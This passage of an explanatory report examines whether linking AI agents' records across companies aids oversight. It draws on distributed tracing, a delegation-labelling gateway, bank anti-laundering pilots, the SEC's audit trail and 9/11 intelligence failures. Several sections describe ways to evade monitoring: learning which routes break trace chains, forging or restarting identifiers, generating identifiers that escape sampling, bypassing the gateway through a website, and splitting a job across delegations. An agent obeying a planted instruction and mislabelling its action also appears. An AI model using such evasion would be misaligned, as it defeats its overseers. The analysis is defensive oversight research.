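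Queues are a common cause of broken traces. The purchasing agent might put approved payments in a queue for another program to send at 6 p.m. If the queue stores the amount and the account but not the trace identifier, the money goes out normally, but the record of the payment isn't linked to the agent's earlier records. Copying the identifier into the queue would fix this for a single payment, but if the program combines 200 payments into one file for the bank, the file has 200 parents. Dapper allowed only one parent, so the whole batch would appear to come from a single request.

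Some records with no apparent origin have no missing link. Dang and colleagues examined 1,088 calls with such records and found that only 15.6% were parts of a user's request that had lost the identifier. More than half were jobs that no user had started or that programmers had separated on purpose, and the rest came from mismatched settings or from the way the system labelled its services. An investigator who treated every such record as suspicious would mostly be examining routine maintenance.

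Dang and colleagues built an AI system that checks whether an orphaned call belongs to a request by replaying real requests on a test copy of the service. If the call appears during the replay but not when the service is idle, it probably does. The system then searches the source code for the point where the identifier was lost, proposes a repair and repeats the replay. The system took a median of 22 minutes per service, while engineers had needed a median of 90 minutes for a single break.

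Over 112 days, the share of call types with a break that needed attention fell from 20.12% to 8.55%. Weighted by traffic, it fell from 6.90% to 1.87%. The paper also reports a fall from 90.46% to 4.69% for 240 repaired calls, but the researchers chose those calls partly because their breaks had disappeared, so the platform-wide figures are a better guide.

Small losses add up over a long chain. If each of ten hand-offs keeps the identifier with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all ten keep it is

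0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

About 32% of chains would split into two pieces, and about 9% into three or more. To keep 95% of the chains whole, each hand-off would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time. If the chance of a loss at each hand-off matched the video platform's traffic-weighted figures, the share of ten-step chains that stayed whole would have risen from about 49% to 83%.

Real breaks are probably less random than this. A queue that drops the identifier tends to drop it every time, so the chain would break consistently on the same routes and stay whole on the rest. That makes faults easier to find and repair, but someone trying to avoid oversight could also learn which routes break the chain.

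### Clocks that disagree

Timestamps from different machines can be misleading. Suppose the purchasing agent's log shows that it requested the change to the bank details at 10:02:05 and got an answer at 10:02:07, but the second agent's log puts the change at 10:01:58. Judging by the timestamps alone, the change came before the request.

With a parent link, an investigator can correct the error. The change must have happened between the request and the answer, so the second agent's clock is between seven and nine seconds slow. Dapper uses the same reasoning to set limits on the times it receives from other machines. Without a link, the investigator might use those times to decide which records belong together, and a nine-second error could lead them to attach the change to the wrong invoice.

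Sigelman and colleagues discuss systems that infer links statistically from the messages alone. These systems require no software changes, but they need more data and make more mistakes. Investigators would have to use a similar method for any company that hadn't passed the identifiers on.

### Why independent sampling destroys chains

Tracing slows software down and uses disk space. When Google traced every request in a web search test, the average response took 16.3% longer. When it traced one request in 1,024, the slowdown was too small to measure, and the first working version of Dapper traced about that share of requests.

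Google could discard so much because it was looking for patterns that recur. Sigelman and colleagues point out that anything notable that happens once in a very busy service will happen thousands of times. Discarding records therefore works for studying slow searches, but it could lose the record of a one-time event such as the manufacturer's $38,000 loss.

Sampling does even more damage when each system makes its own choice. If five systems each keep a random 10% of their records, the chance that all five parts of a chain survive is

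0.1⁵ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. A company with a thousand invoices a day would get a complete chain about once every 100 days. It would have at least one surviving record for 41% of its invoices, but almost all of these would be fragments.

If the systems agreed on which chains to keep, they would keep 10% of them whole, or 100 a day. They can agree without communicating. Dapper's collectors use a fixed calculation to turn the trace identifier into a number between 0 and 1, and keep the record if the number is below a threshold. All spans in a trace share an identifier, so the collectors keep either all of them or none. Alternatively, the caller can set the Trace Context flag and the next service can follow it. But the flag is only a recommendation, because the caller may be faulty or dishonest and the next service may be too busy to comply.

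Shared sampling would still lose nine frauds in ten. It might do worse against a careful fraudster, since whoever starts a trace also chooses its identifier and could keep generating new ones until the calculation gave a number above the threshold, which would exclude the trace from the sample. Oversight records therefore need a different rule, such as keeping every payment and every change of bank details. Banks already keep records of all their payments, so sampling is more likely to discard the technical record that connects a payment to an agent's task.

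### Outside identifiers and trust

A company may also remove an identifier on purpose. Trace Context allows a service to start a new trace when a request arrives from outside, because an identifier could help others work out which requests came from the same customer. The standard describes these privacy concerns as "theoretical rather than practical" and recommends doing so as rarely as possible, for example only when a login request crosses the company's boundary.

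W3C warns that an attacker could make a service's monitoring data useless by sending it forged identifiers that clash with real ones. An attacker could also run up the company's bill by asking for every request to be recorded. A cautious bank would therefore have good reason to replace the manufacturer's identifier with its own. If it kept a private list matching old identifiers to new ones, only investigators with a legal right to request the list could still follow the chain.

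### One company or many

Tracing worked well at Google partly because the company's software was unusually uniform. Nearly all communication between programs went through one framework, so fewer than 1,000 lines of core code in each of two languages could cover most of the company's software. Out of thousands of applications, only 73 needed programmers to pass the identifier along by hand.

The video platform had more varied software and far more breaks, but its engineers could still read the source code, run test traffic and ask the owners of a service to accept a repair. Owners approved 96 of the 114 repairs they reviewed. Companies don't have this access to each other's systems. If the manufacturer's accounts provider dropped the identifier, the manufacturer could complain or change provider, but it couldn't search the provider's code for the faulty queue.

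The incentives also differ. Within a company, most teams gain from finding faults quickly, but an outside accounts provider would pay for extra records that might show its software had accepted a suspicious change.

Tracing also depends on everyone passing on the identifier honestly. The traceparent line has no signature, so it doesn't prove who created it. A dishonest participant could start a new trace before a harmful step, or copy an identifier from someone else's task to implicate them. Agent identity standards now in development might help show who made a call, but they wouldn't force anyone to record it.

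The purchasing fraud would be hard to trace in full even if the fraudster didn't tamper with the tracing data. The manufacturer's trace begins when its agent starts work, after the fraudster has broken into the supplier's mailbox, and probably ends at the manufacturer's bank. The 40 similar emails to other companies would start 40 separate traces with no identifier in common, so tracing could help to reconstruct one company's loss but wouldn't reveal the wider campaign.

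### A gateway that labels each action

An ordinary trace can also leave open which delegation an action belonged to, as Mishra and Sharad proved. Their remedy is a common event format, which a gateway between the agents and their tools would apply. They set four requirements:

- Every event has a lasting label for the delegation it took place under.
- The record treats authority and causation separately, so a delegation doesn't have to match a trace.
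- When an agent passes on authority, the new delegation points back to the old one, so that a search can include everything that followed.
- Different tools' records use the same words for actions and resources.

By their assessment, ordinary audit logs fail the first three and only partly meet the last. OpenTelemetry can carry a delegation label but doesn't define what the label means or who may issue it.

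When the manufacturer's accounts manager asks the purchasing agent to pay the week's invoices, the gateway checks who the manager is and issues a label, D1. It attaches D1 to each tool call that agent makes. When the purchasing agent hands work to the second agent, the gateway issues a new label, D1a, that points back to D1. The gateway also translates each tool's commands into common verbs, such as "read", "write", "share" and "invoke". If it can't find a delegation for a call, it marks the event as unknown instead of leaving a blank.

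The change of bank details would then produce an event like this one:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 10:02:06 |
| Event identifier | E4 |
| Delegation | D1a |
| Parent delegation (optional) | D1 |
| Person who delegated the task | Accounts manager |
| Agent | Supplier-file agent |
| Tool | Accounts system |
| Action | Write |
| Resource (optional) | The supplier's record |

A search for D1 and everything below it would find the reading of the email, the change, the approval and the payment, even if a retry after lunch had started a new trace. The events contain no prompts or message text, so they reveal less than full logs.

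The gateway still has to match each call to a task. It can do this if each manager's task runs in its own session with separate credentials. If one session mixes both managers' tasks, the gateway may have to rely on what the agent reports, which Mishra and Sharad rightly treat as an untrusted hint. An agent that follows a planted instruction to change bank details might also follow one to record the change as part of the purchasing manager's tidying job.

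### How well the gateway worked in tests

Mishra and Sharad tested the idea mainly in a simulation with 10,000 users and 100,000 agents. In tasks where agents read from several tools in parallel, the median delegation was split into 35 unconnected pieces, and grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of each delegation's events. In tasks with many retries, the medians were 55 pieces and 4%. In tasks where agents started other agents, each delegation happened to produce a single connected trace, and the median recovery was 100%.

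Combining traces, session numbers and time windows, roughly as security teams do now, recovered a median of 100% of a delegation's true events in all three types. This measure, called recall, doesn't count events that the method wrongly includes, so a method that put every event in the company into one group would also score 100%. The result therefore doesn't show that the combination rivals the gateway. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about which method produced some of the weaker scores.

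The gateway scored 100% on the events it covered, but this follows from the design, because the test compared the gateway's labels with the true delegations that the gateway itself had recorded. The simulation is therefore better evidence that traces scatter than that the gateway works.

The measurements of overhead are more informative, though they come from a small deployment that produced about 70,000 events. The labels increased the average event from 341 to 588 bytes and delayed 95% of tool calls by no more than 0.29 milliseconds. Mishra and Sharad also estimate that an analyst would need 1 to 3 steps to answer a typical question instead of 6 to 14. If the overhead stays near this level in larger systems, it is unlikely to stop companies from using a gateway.

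### Actions that bypass the gateway

Incomplete coverage is a bigger problem, because even perfect recall for covered events doesn't account for the missing ones. In the simulation, the gateway covered only 80% of tool calls. If each call had an independent 80% chance of being covered, the gateway would have a complete record of a five-call task about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

If the second agent had changed the bank details through the accounts system's website instead of the gateway, the record would show the agent reading an email and later ordering a payment, but not the change. Mishra and Sharad suggest that a gap like this can be a warning, because investigators can compare the events with a list of the tools an agent was supposed to use. But agents choose their tools as they go, and a tool that produced no events may not have been needed. A gap is much stronger evidence if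 the company's network blocks every route except the gateway. The manufacturer could block its own agents this way, but not its supplier's.

Someone could also stay inside the gateway and split a job into many delegations. Ten might each read one confidential document, and an eleventh might send a summary outside the company. No single delegation would look alarming, but all eleven labels would trace back to the same person, so an analyst could search by person. This works as long as one company's gateway verifies everyone's identity. If the eleven delegations came from people at different companies, there might be no common name to search for.

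### A test between companies

Neither Dang and colleagues nor Mishra and Sharad tested whether records could be linked between companies. A useful test might involve six organisations: a model developer, a deployer, a cloud host, an email provider, an accounts provider and a bank with test accounts. Real agents would carry out 1,000 ordinary purchasing tasks with dummy money, under each organisation's normal logging and sampling settings. Some tasks would include queues and retries, and some agents would work for two managers at once.

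The testers would need to know the true chains without relying on the gateway. The video platform's engineers checked some services by attaching a marker to incoming requests and seeing whether it appeared in the outgoing ones. The testers could similarly hide a unique code in the business content of each task, such as the product description, and remove it from the records before anyone tried to link them.

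A separate team would then reassemble the chains from the records the organisations agreed to release. It would do this twice, first with trace identifiers and delegation labels, then with only times, amounts and account names. The results should include the share of chains fully recovered, the share of links that joined the wrong records, and how long the work took. With 1,000 tasks, a recovery rate of about 60% would have a margin of error of roughly three percentage points.

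In a second round, one organisation would secretly try to hide some of its actions. It could restart traces, copy identifiers from other tasks, or send an agent through a website to avoid the gateway.

If the team recovered 95% of the chains in the honest round with few wrong links, technical difficulty would no longer be a good reason to reject joined records. If recovery collapsed in the second round, those records could still help honest companies investigate mistakes and planted instructions, but regulators couldn't rely on them against a deployer like the dating-app studio. If times and amounts linked records almost as well as the labels did, companies might do better to skip the gateway and keep their existing logs for longer than 30 days.

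## Does pooling records detect more, and at what cost? Evidence from financial surveillance

If investigators could link several companies' records, they would still need to know whether searching them together finds harm that each company would miss alone, and how many innocent people the search would flag. Banks and stock-market regulators have long dealt with this problem, because criminals deliberately spread transactions across institutions that can't see each other's records.

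### What each bank sees

Suppose the fraudster wants to move the manufacturer's $38,000 out of reach before anyone complains. The fraudster sends $9,500 from the account that received the money to each of four money mules, who all use different banks. Money mules pass on stolen funds for a fee, sometimes without knowing where the money came from. Each of the four keeps $300 and sends $9,200 to the same account abroad, which receives $36,800 in total.

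The first bank sees a customer receive a business payment and pay four people. Each mule's bank sees one sum come in and a slightly smaller one go out, which also happens when someone sells a car and buys another. The foreign bank sees four deposits. Only someone with records from all six banks could see the money split up and come back together.

Investigators call this layering, and real schemes often have many more layers. In a related method called smurfing, launderers split a large sum into amounts small enough to avoid the reports banks must file on larger ones.

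Many banks look for money laundering with fixed rules, such as an alert for any transfer above a certain size. According to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023), an estimated 90 to 95% of all alerts are false positives. Banks that fear a penalty may also drop customers who don't seem worth the trouble, or report doubtful cases, which takes up the authorities' time.

### Simulated launderers

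Project Aurora tested whether a wider view of payments would expose more money launderers. The Innovation Hub, a research arm of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), ran the project. Its researchers simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and companies who used 29 financial institutions in six countries, then hid layering and smurfing schemes in the data. None of the schemes lasted more than 14 days.

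The researchers searched the payments using three views of the data. In the first, each institution could see only its own customers' transactions. In the second, a monitor could see all the payments in one country, and in the third, the payments in all six countries. For each view, they tried a set of fixed rules and four machine-learning models.

Within single institutions, the rules found at most 25% of the launderers, and machine learning found more than twice as many. Using data from all six countries, the best model, a graph neural network, found about 80%. This type of model can learn from the pattern of who pays whom.

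The wider view also reduced false positives. Compared with rules applied within single institutions, most of the machine-learning models trained on known launderers produced about 40% fewer false positives when each institution worked alone and about 75% fewer with a national view.

Two of the models, however, gained little recall from the extra data. The BIS Innovation Hub attributes this mainly to the use of general, untuned versions of every model. The graph neural network could use the links between accounts, so it had more to gain from data on the whole network. A central store of agents' records would likewise be of limited use if its staff examined each company's log separately.

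### A better method or more data?

In Aurora's best-known result, machine learning on pooled, privacy-protected data found about 75% of launderers, while fixed rules inside single institutions found about 25%. This is the basis for the claim that pooling can find up to three times as many launderers, but the comparison changes both the method and the data, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from pooling.

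An institution could get much of the improvement without sharing anything. Switching from rules to machine learning would take it from 25% to at least 50%, and pooling would then take it from there to 75%. As a rough calculation,

25% × 2 (better method) × 1.5 (wider data) = 75%.

Because machine learning found more than twice as many launderers, the wider data increased the number found by a factor of somewhat less than 1.5. That is still a large gain, but much smaller than the headline figure.

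The same mistake is easy to make with AI agents. Few organisations in Strata's survey could trace their agents everywhere, so almost any central store would look impressive beside current practice. A fair test would compare it with companies that had already turned on logging, given each agent its own login and used a good monitor. Otherwise the store would get credit for improvements that each company could have made alone.

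### Detection on disguised data

Aurora also tested whether institutions could pool payments without revealing them. The researchers first tried fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it. The encrypted payments were too large to process, even on a system with up to 70 gigabytes of memory. The researchers then encrypted only the sensitive identifiers, such as account numbers, and added random noise to the payment details.

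Some arrangements also used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares what the model has learned but not the payment records. The table shows how the arrangements performed. The reductions in false positives are relative to rules applied within single institutions.

| What the participants pool | Method | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
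|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Rules | Up to 25% | None (the baseline) |
| Nothing | Machine learning | More than twice as many | About 40% |
| All payments in six countries, undisguised | Graph neural network | About 80% | More than 75% |
| Disguised payments within each country | Best model | About 60% | Close to 80% |
| Disguised payments across six countries | Best model | About 75% | 80% |
| Disguised payments within each country, and model updates between countries | Best model | About 70% | More than 75% |
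| Model updates only | Best model | Between 60% and 70% | 40% |

The disguise lowered recall by about five percentage points at the international level, which seems modest. But the 60% for national pooling is less than ten points above what machine learning achieved inside single institutions. The greater benefit of national pooling was fewer false positives.

Sharing only model updates had almost the opposite result. It improved recall, but reduced false positives no more than machine learning did within single institutions. It also tended to miss the links between launderers, because each institution still searched only its own payments. In the $38,000 example, a mule's bank might learn from other banks that a deposit followed by a slightly smaller transfer is suspicious, but it still couldn't see the other three mules.

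Disguised data can also remain personal. The BIS Innovation Hub notes that anyone with the decryption key could link an encrypted account number to its owner, and that outside information might identify people despite the noise. It didn't test secure multi-party computation, another kind of encrypted analysis, which might work better for a narrow search like the one for the directory fraud.

All of these results come from unusually tidy data, in which every institution used the same fields, no entry was missing, and the launderers didn't change their methods to avoid the monitor. The researchers recommended trials with real payments. In July 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub's web page *Project Aurora* announced a second phase that would include real-world tests, but gave no results from them.

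### Wide records and detailed records

In June 2025, the BIS Innovation Hub's London centre and the Bank of England published *Project Hertha*, which examined how much a payment operator could add to what banks already knew. A payment operator runs the system that moves money between banks. The project simulated a year of 308 million transactions, using 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks. The simulation included 2,000 money laundering schemes of ten types.

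Each bank had full information about its own customers, including payments by other methods, such as cash. The operator could see payments among all eight banks, but only their time, amount and purpose, and codes standing for the sender and recipient.

The operator found 39% of the illicit accounts, and the banks found 44%, so detailed records of a few customers were slightly more useful than thin records of everyone. When the banks added the operator's findings to their own data, they found 49%. The Hub reports this gain of five percentage points as a 12% improvement, which is relative to the banks' 44%.

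The benefit was greater for types of laundering that were absent from the models' training data. The banks found 33% of the accounts involved on their own and 41% with the operator's help, which the Hub reports as a 26% improvement. For familiar types, the share rose from 52% to 57%. The operator's view was most useful for schemes with many accounts at different banks, and in some of these the collaboration doubled a combined measure of accuracy. It was much less useful for schemes that used few accounts and mixed several payment methods.

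If the banks had relied on the operator's risk scores instead of their own, they would have done worse than before. The best results came from feeding the operator's scores into the banks' own models, which used past investigations to learn when the scores helped.

A deployer of AI agents is in roughly the same position as the banks, and a common body that holds short, standard records is in roughly the same position as the operator. The common body could see the same new account appear in 40 companies' supplier files, while the manufacturer could check whether anyone had phoned the supplier. Hertha suggests that the common body should send its suspicions to the deployers and not try to replace their monitoring.

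Hertha's conditions differ from the manufacturer's, though. The simulation had no business accounts or payments between companies, so it included nothing like the $38,000 invoice. Its models also trained on accurate labels of which accounts were illicit, and real banks have far fewer of these labels. The BIS Innovation Hub cites a Europol estimate that authorities recover less than 2% of laundered money, and most of the remaining cases probably never receive a label.

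Training on labelled past cases greatly improved detection. With the operator's data, a model trained this way found 39% of the illicit accounts, but one that looked only for unusual behaviour found 6%. Between 92% and 95% of the accounts that the second kind of model flagged were innocent. Someone starting a central store of agents' records today would have few confirmed cases of harmful action chains to learn from, so they might have to begin with a model closer to the second kind.

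### What the percentages mean in alerts

In Hertha, 1% of the accounts were illicit, and for the main comparisons each model flagged the 1% it rated riskiest. Among 100,000 accounts, that would mean 1,000 illicit accounts and 1,000 alerts to review.

| Who searches | Illicit accounts found | Illicit accounts missed | Innocent accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment operator alone | 390 | 610 | 610 |
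| Banks alone | 440 | 560 | 560 |
| Banks with the operator's findings | 490 | 510 | 510 |

With the operator's help, the banks would find 50 more illicit accounts and bother 50 fewer innocent customers, without investigating any more alerts. But more than half of the alerts would still be false, and more than half of the illicit accounts would go undetected.

Users can choose how many alerts a model produces. When the operator's model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of them were innocent. With the setting loosened until the model found 51% of the illicit accounts, 73% of its alerts were wrong. A monitor that automatically blocks payments would need something like the strict setting, while an investigator with time to check each case could use a looser one.

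People use "false positive rate" for two different quantities, and confusing them can make a monitor look much better than it is. One is the share of alerts that are wrong, which is 51% for the banks with the operator's help. The other is the share of innocent accounts that the monitor flags, which is only about 0.5% (510 of 99,000).

The second figure sounds excellent, but whether it is good enough depends on how rare the harm is. Let *p* be the share of cases that are harmful, *r* the monitor's recall, and *f* the share of harmless cases that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then

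*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.01, *r* = 0.49 and *f* = 0.00515, 49% of the alerts are real, as in the table. Suppose a monitor of the same quality checks agents at a company that pays a thousand invoices a day, of which one in 10,000 is fraudulent. With *p* = 0.0001, less than 1% of the alerts are real. Over 20 working days, the company would handle 20,000 invoices, including two frauds. The monitor would catch about one fraud and raise about 103 false alarms.

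For half of its alerts to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless invoice in 20,000, compared with about one harmless account in 200 in Hertha. Pooling could help by adding evidence that no single company has. For example, an alert that a supplier's bank details have changed deserves little attention in a busy accounts department, but it deserves a great deal if 40 unrelated suppliers' details have changed to the same account. Applying the same weak test to more records, without that comparison, would just produce more alerts.

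### Joint monitoring in the Netherlands and Singapore

In 2020, five Dutch banks, including ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO, founded Transaction Monitoring Netherlands to pool real payment data and search it for patterns that no single bank could see. It received the data with customers' identities replaced by codes. The arrangement was similar to Aurora's national one, and the BIS Innovation Hub mentioned it as an existing example.

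The banks wound down the joint monitoring in 2024 because of new EU law. The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted that year, lets banks share information within limits, mainly about customers or transactions that already present a higher risk. The Dutch scheme needed much broader permission because it searched ordinary customers' payments for suspicious ones.

In Singapore, banks instead share information about customers they already suspect. In April 2024, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, launched COSMIC, a platform through which six large banks can do this. A bank can ask another about a customer, or send it a warning, when the customer's behaviour shows enough signs of financial crime. The law protects banks that share information properly. The Authority is expanding the platform in 2026.

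In the laundering example, COSMIC could help if one mule's bank became suspicious and asked the first bank where the money had come from. It would not help if all six banks thought their own part looked normal. The Dutch scheme could in principle have found the laundering in that second case, where a joined record is most needed.

Neither scheme appears to have published how many launderers the banks caught together that they would have missed separately. A count of warnings or reports wouldn't show whether pooling detects more, because the banks might have found many of the same customers anyway. Real-world recall also can't be calculated the way Aurora did, because nobody knows how many launderers there are.

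Banks could test whether pooling improves detection by running joint and separate monitoring on the same payments for a year, investigating a random sample of the alerts from each, and counting the confirmed cases that only the joint search found. They could also plant test schemes with their own money and see which ones the monitors caught. Until someone publishes such a comparison, the best evidence that pooling improves detection comes from simulations. Real institutions are the best source of evidence on what it takes to keep a pool running.

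### The US stock market's audit trail

The largest such experiment is the single audit trail that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US stock market, introduced after the crash of 6 May 2010. Share prices plunged that day and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators needed nearly five months to publish a full account, partly because they had to assemble records from many trading venues. The SEC proposed the audit trail rule on 26 May 2010 and adopted it in 2012.

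Before this, regulators mostly combined records when they needed them. Brokers answered their questions on paper forms called blue sheets until the late 1980s, when an electronic version that is still in use replaced the paper. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), blue sheets cover completed trades but not orders that a trader changed or cancelled. Some markets had fuller audit trails, but combining them was slow and prone to error, partly because the records did not always share an identifier.

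Cancelled orders matter because some traders place large orders they never intend to complete, to make others think demand is rising. Investigators who see only completed trades miss this tactic. Similarly, a list of an AI purchasing agent's completed payments would omit its three failed attempts to change a supplier's bank details.

The Consolidated Audit Trail records every order for US shares and listed options, from the moment a broker receives it until it is filled or cancelled. Brokers and exchanges attach their own identifiers as they pass an order along. A central processor links these identifiers into a chain and gives it a single number. This resembles distributed tracing, except that the law requires every participant to report.

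The SEC approved the exchanges' plan in 2016, and brokers began reporting in stages in 2020. The exchanges declared the system fully operational in July 2024, 12 years after the rule was adopted and 14 years after the crash.

### Why the audit trail cost so much

In 2016, the SEC expected the trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges initially approved a 2025 budget of more than $248 million, over four times that estimate.

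The system went far over budget, and the main surprise was the volume of data. The original plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024. The SEC had expected to pay about $3.82 per million records. At 2024's volume, the 2025 budget works out at about $1.61 per million events, which is less than half the planned rate if a record and an event are comparable.

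Much of the new volume probably came from computers that constantly update their prices. The SEC calculates that the median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. A trading firm can issue another quote for almost nothing, but the audit trail has to process and store it. A central store of agents' actions would face the same problem, since an agent can make a thousand tool calls as easily as ten. The store's operator could budget sensibly only by limiting which events must be reported, for instance to payments, deletions and permission changes.

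Others blame the way the trail was run. In *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, points to "insular decision making" and flaws in the trail's funding. The exchanges governed the system, but the whole industry paid for it. In 2025 a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's order on how to divide the costs. SIFMA's members have an obvious interest in someone else paying, but the complaint about incentives is plausible, because a body that can pass its costs on to others has less reason to control them.

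The SEC and the exchanges have since made the system cheaper and less intrusive by reducing some of the processing and keeping data for less time. The 2026 budget fell to about $156 million, which is still nearly three times the original estimate.

The SEC also cut back the collection of personal data in stages. In 2020, it let the exchanges leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and individuals' account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent and let the exchanges delete the data they had already collected. *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026) reports that a lapse in the SEC's handling of sensitive data had added to the pressure.

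The trail can still follow one customer across several brokers, because it gives each customer a code. A regulator has to ask the broker separately for the customer's name. The US stock market therefore now combines two designs, a central store for what happened and requests for who did it. Chan and colleagues suggested a similar separation for agents' records.

### The latest plan for the trail

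In April 2026, the SEC opened a review of the effectiveness, use and cost of the trail, which had taken 12 years to build. The trail has given regulators information they lacked, but there is no equivalent of Aurora's recall figure to show how much more manipulation they catch.

SEC chair Paul Atkins said in August that the agency would restructure the trail (Roland, 2026, *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*). On 20 November, the SEC proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the system itself and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting largely the same data. Randall says the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual costs, but the 2026 budget was already $92 million below the original 2025 budget, so most of that saving may have come from earlier changes.

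Under the SEC's proposal, 29 exchanges and associations would hand over control of trade data to the SEC, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Several of them, including Nasdaq and Cboe, supported funding from Congress, as did SIFMA and the trading firm Citadel. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

The proposal would also require most firms to keep the clocks that time their trading within 50 milliseconds of the official time, check them before the market opens and during the day, and save the results for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual orders could be up to a second off. The second agent's clock in the purchasing fraud was at least seven seconds slow, which is far outside either limit.

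If the plan goes ahead, the government will take over the trail from the shared body that industry runs under a regulator's orders. The exchanges had years to make the shared arrangement work, a legal duty to do so and a regulator watching them. A similar body for AI agents would start without these advantages.

### Where the comparison with AI agents holds

Financial surveillance is most relevant when an agent spends money. Hertha's payment operator could help with problems like the directory fraud, in which 600 companies each paid $480. Without access to the agents' prompts, the operator could see many accounts at different banks start paying the same new account, and the companies could check whether they had ordered a listing.

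Monitoring of AI agents, like monitoring of bank accounts, won't improve unless someone reports back which suspicions were correct.

The evidence from financial surveillance is weaker for everything an agent does besides making payments. Every payment has an amount, a currency, a time, a sender and a recipient, so a computer can add up four transfers of $9,500 and compare the total with the original $38,000. Reading a confidential file or persuading another agent to change a record has no comparable unit. Two companies may describe the same action in different words, or use the same words for different actions. Even banks, which have common formats, struggle with inconsistent data.

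Money also leaves one account when it enters another, so if a transfer record is missing, the balances won't match and someone can look for the gap. But when an agent copies a customer list to another system, the first system may still look normal. A shared format for agents' actions would make records easier to compare, but it wouldn't provide this check.

The institutions differ at least as much as the records. Banks need a licence, must identify their customers and can face heavy penalties for failing to monitor them. The SEC could require every exchange and broker to report to the audit trail because it already regulated them. Anyone can download a model and run an agent without registering. The email services and accounting software that agents use don't have to identify customers or report suspicions as banks do. A fraudster who runs an agent at home doesn't have to send its logs to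 anyone, but usually needs a bank account to collect the money.

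## Does the holder understand the records and act? Evidence from intelligence agencies

An alert is useful only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it. Some of the best-documented failures at this stage come from US intelligence agencies, whose reports have no common format and may identify a suspect only by a first name. Intelligence fusion means combining reports from several agencies so that analysts can recognize a threat when each agency has only a fragment of the evidence. Official inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the attempted bombing of an airliner on 25 December 2009 traced who had which fragments and what they did with them.

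### The facts that never met in 2001

By January 2000, the agencies were aware of two of the September 2001 hijackers, Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi. That month, the CIA tracked Mihdhar to a meeting in Kuala Lumpur, learned that he had a US visa, and lost him in Bangkok. He and Hazmi landed in Los Angeles on 15 January and used their real names in the United States.

The 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the official report on the attacks, follows this lead and several others through the summer of 2001. The table also draws on a later chapter, *Foresight-and Hindsight*. Khallad, in the third row, was a senior al Qaeda figure who helped direct the bombing of the warship USS Cole in October 2000.

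| Fact | Who had it | Why it went no further |
|---|---|---|
| The "Nawaf" in some intercepted messages was probably Nawaf al Hazmi, an old friend of Mihdhar | National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications | The NSA waited for another agency to ask |
| Mihdhar had a US visa, and Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles | CIA | The CIA did not tell the FBI or put either man on a watchlist at the time |
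| Khallad had been in Kuala Lumpur with Mihdhar | CIA | The identification appeared only in internal CIA reports |
| A student with little knowledge of flying, Zacarias Moussaoui, wanted to practise on a Boeing 747 simulator | FBI in Minneapolis | FBI headquarters doubted the evidence against him, and its message to other agencies omitted the local agent's view that he planned a hijacking |
| Many people of interest to investigators were attending flight schools in Arizona | FBI in Phoenix | No manager at headquarters saw the agent's memo before the attacks |
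| Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned the attacks, was recruiting people to travel to the United States | CIA | No unit had the job of analysing new reports about him |

On 11 June 2001, FBI and CIA staff who together knew a great deal about Mihdhar met in New York. FBI agents investigating the Cole bombing looked at surveillance photographs from Kuala Lumpur and asked why someone had taken them. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa, Hazmi's flight and the link to Khallad. Nobody asked him directly what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later told investigators that he wasn't authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information.

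An FBI analyst at the meeting had found NSA reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. The New York agents already knew of the facility from an earlier case and would have recognised its importance. But the reports carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission, so she did not mention them. Mihdhar received a new US visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July.

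The search for Mihdhar began when a CIA official working at the FBI asked an FBI analyst to reread the Kuala Lumpur material in her free time. On 21 August, she found the old cable about Hazmi's flight and saw at once what it meant. Within three days, Mihdhar and Hazmi were on a watchlist. The FBI then sent its New York office a request to find Mihdhar, but marked it "routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office assigned the search to one agent, who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. An experienced agent on the Cole case wanted to join, but colleagues who misunderstood the rules separating intelligence work from criminal investigations told him he wasn't allowed to.

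Barriers to sharing clearly contributed to the failure, and the New York agents would probably have started looking for Mihdhar in June if they had known what the CIA knew. But lack of access wasn't the only problem. Several people in the CIA's Bin Ladin unit opened the cable about Hazmi in March 2000, and none of them acted on it. In May 2001, another CIA official reread the cables, including the one about Mihdhar's visa, and also did nothing. The 9/11 Commission concluded that, with more people and a different approach, the FBI might have found the two men, though it would have needed luck as well as skill.

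### A centre with the reports in reach

In *How to Do It?*, the 9/11 Commission identifies the underlying problem as that nobody was in charge of a case and able to draw on every agency's information, assign tasks and follow them through. It thought that phrases such as "information sharing" and "connecting the dots" described symptoms of this problem. It recommended a National Counterterrorism Center (NCTC) staffed from all the agencies. In its example, the NSA learns that a suspect is travelling to Bangkok and Kuala Lumpur. The centre works out who he is, asks the CIA to follow him abroad and border officials to watch for him at home, and tracks whether they do. The agencies would still carry out the operations themselves.

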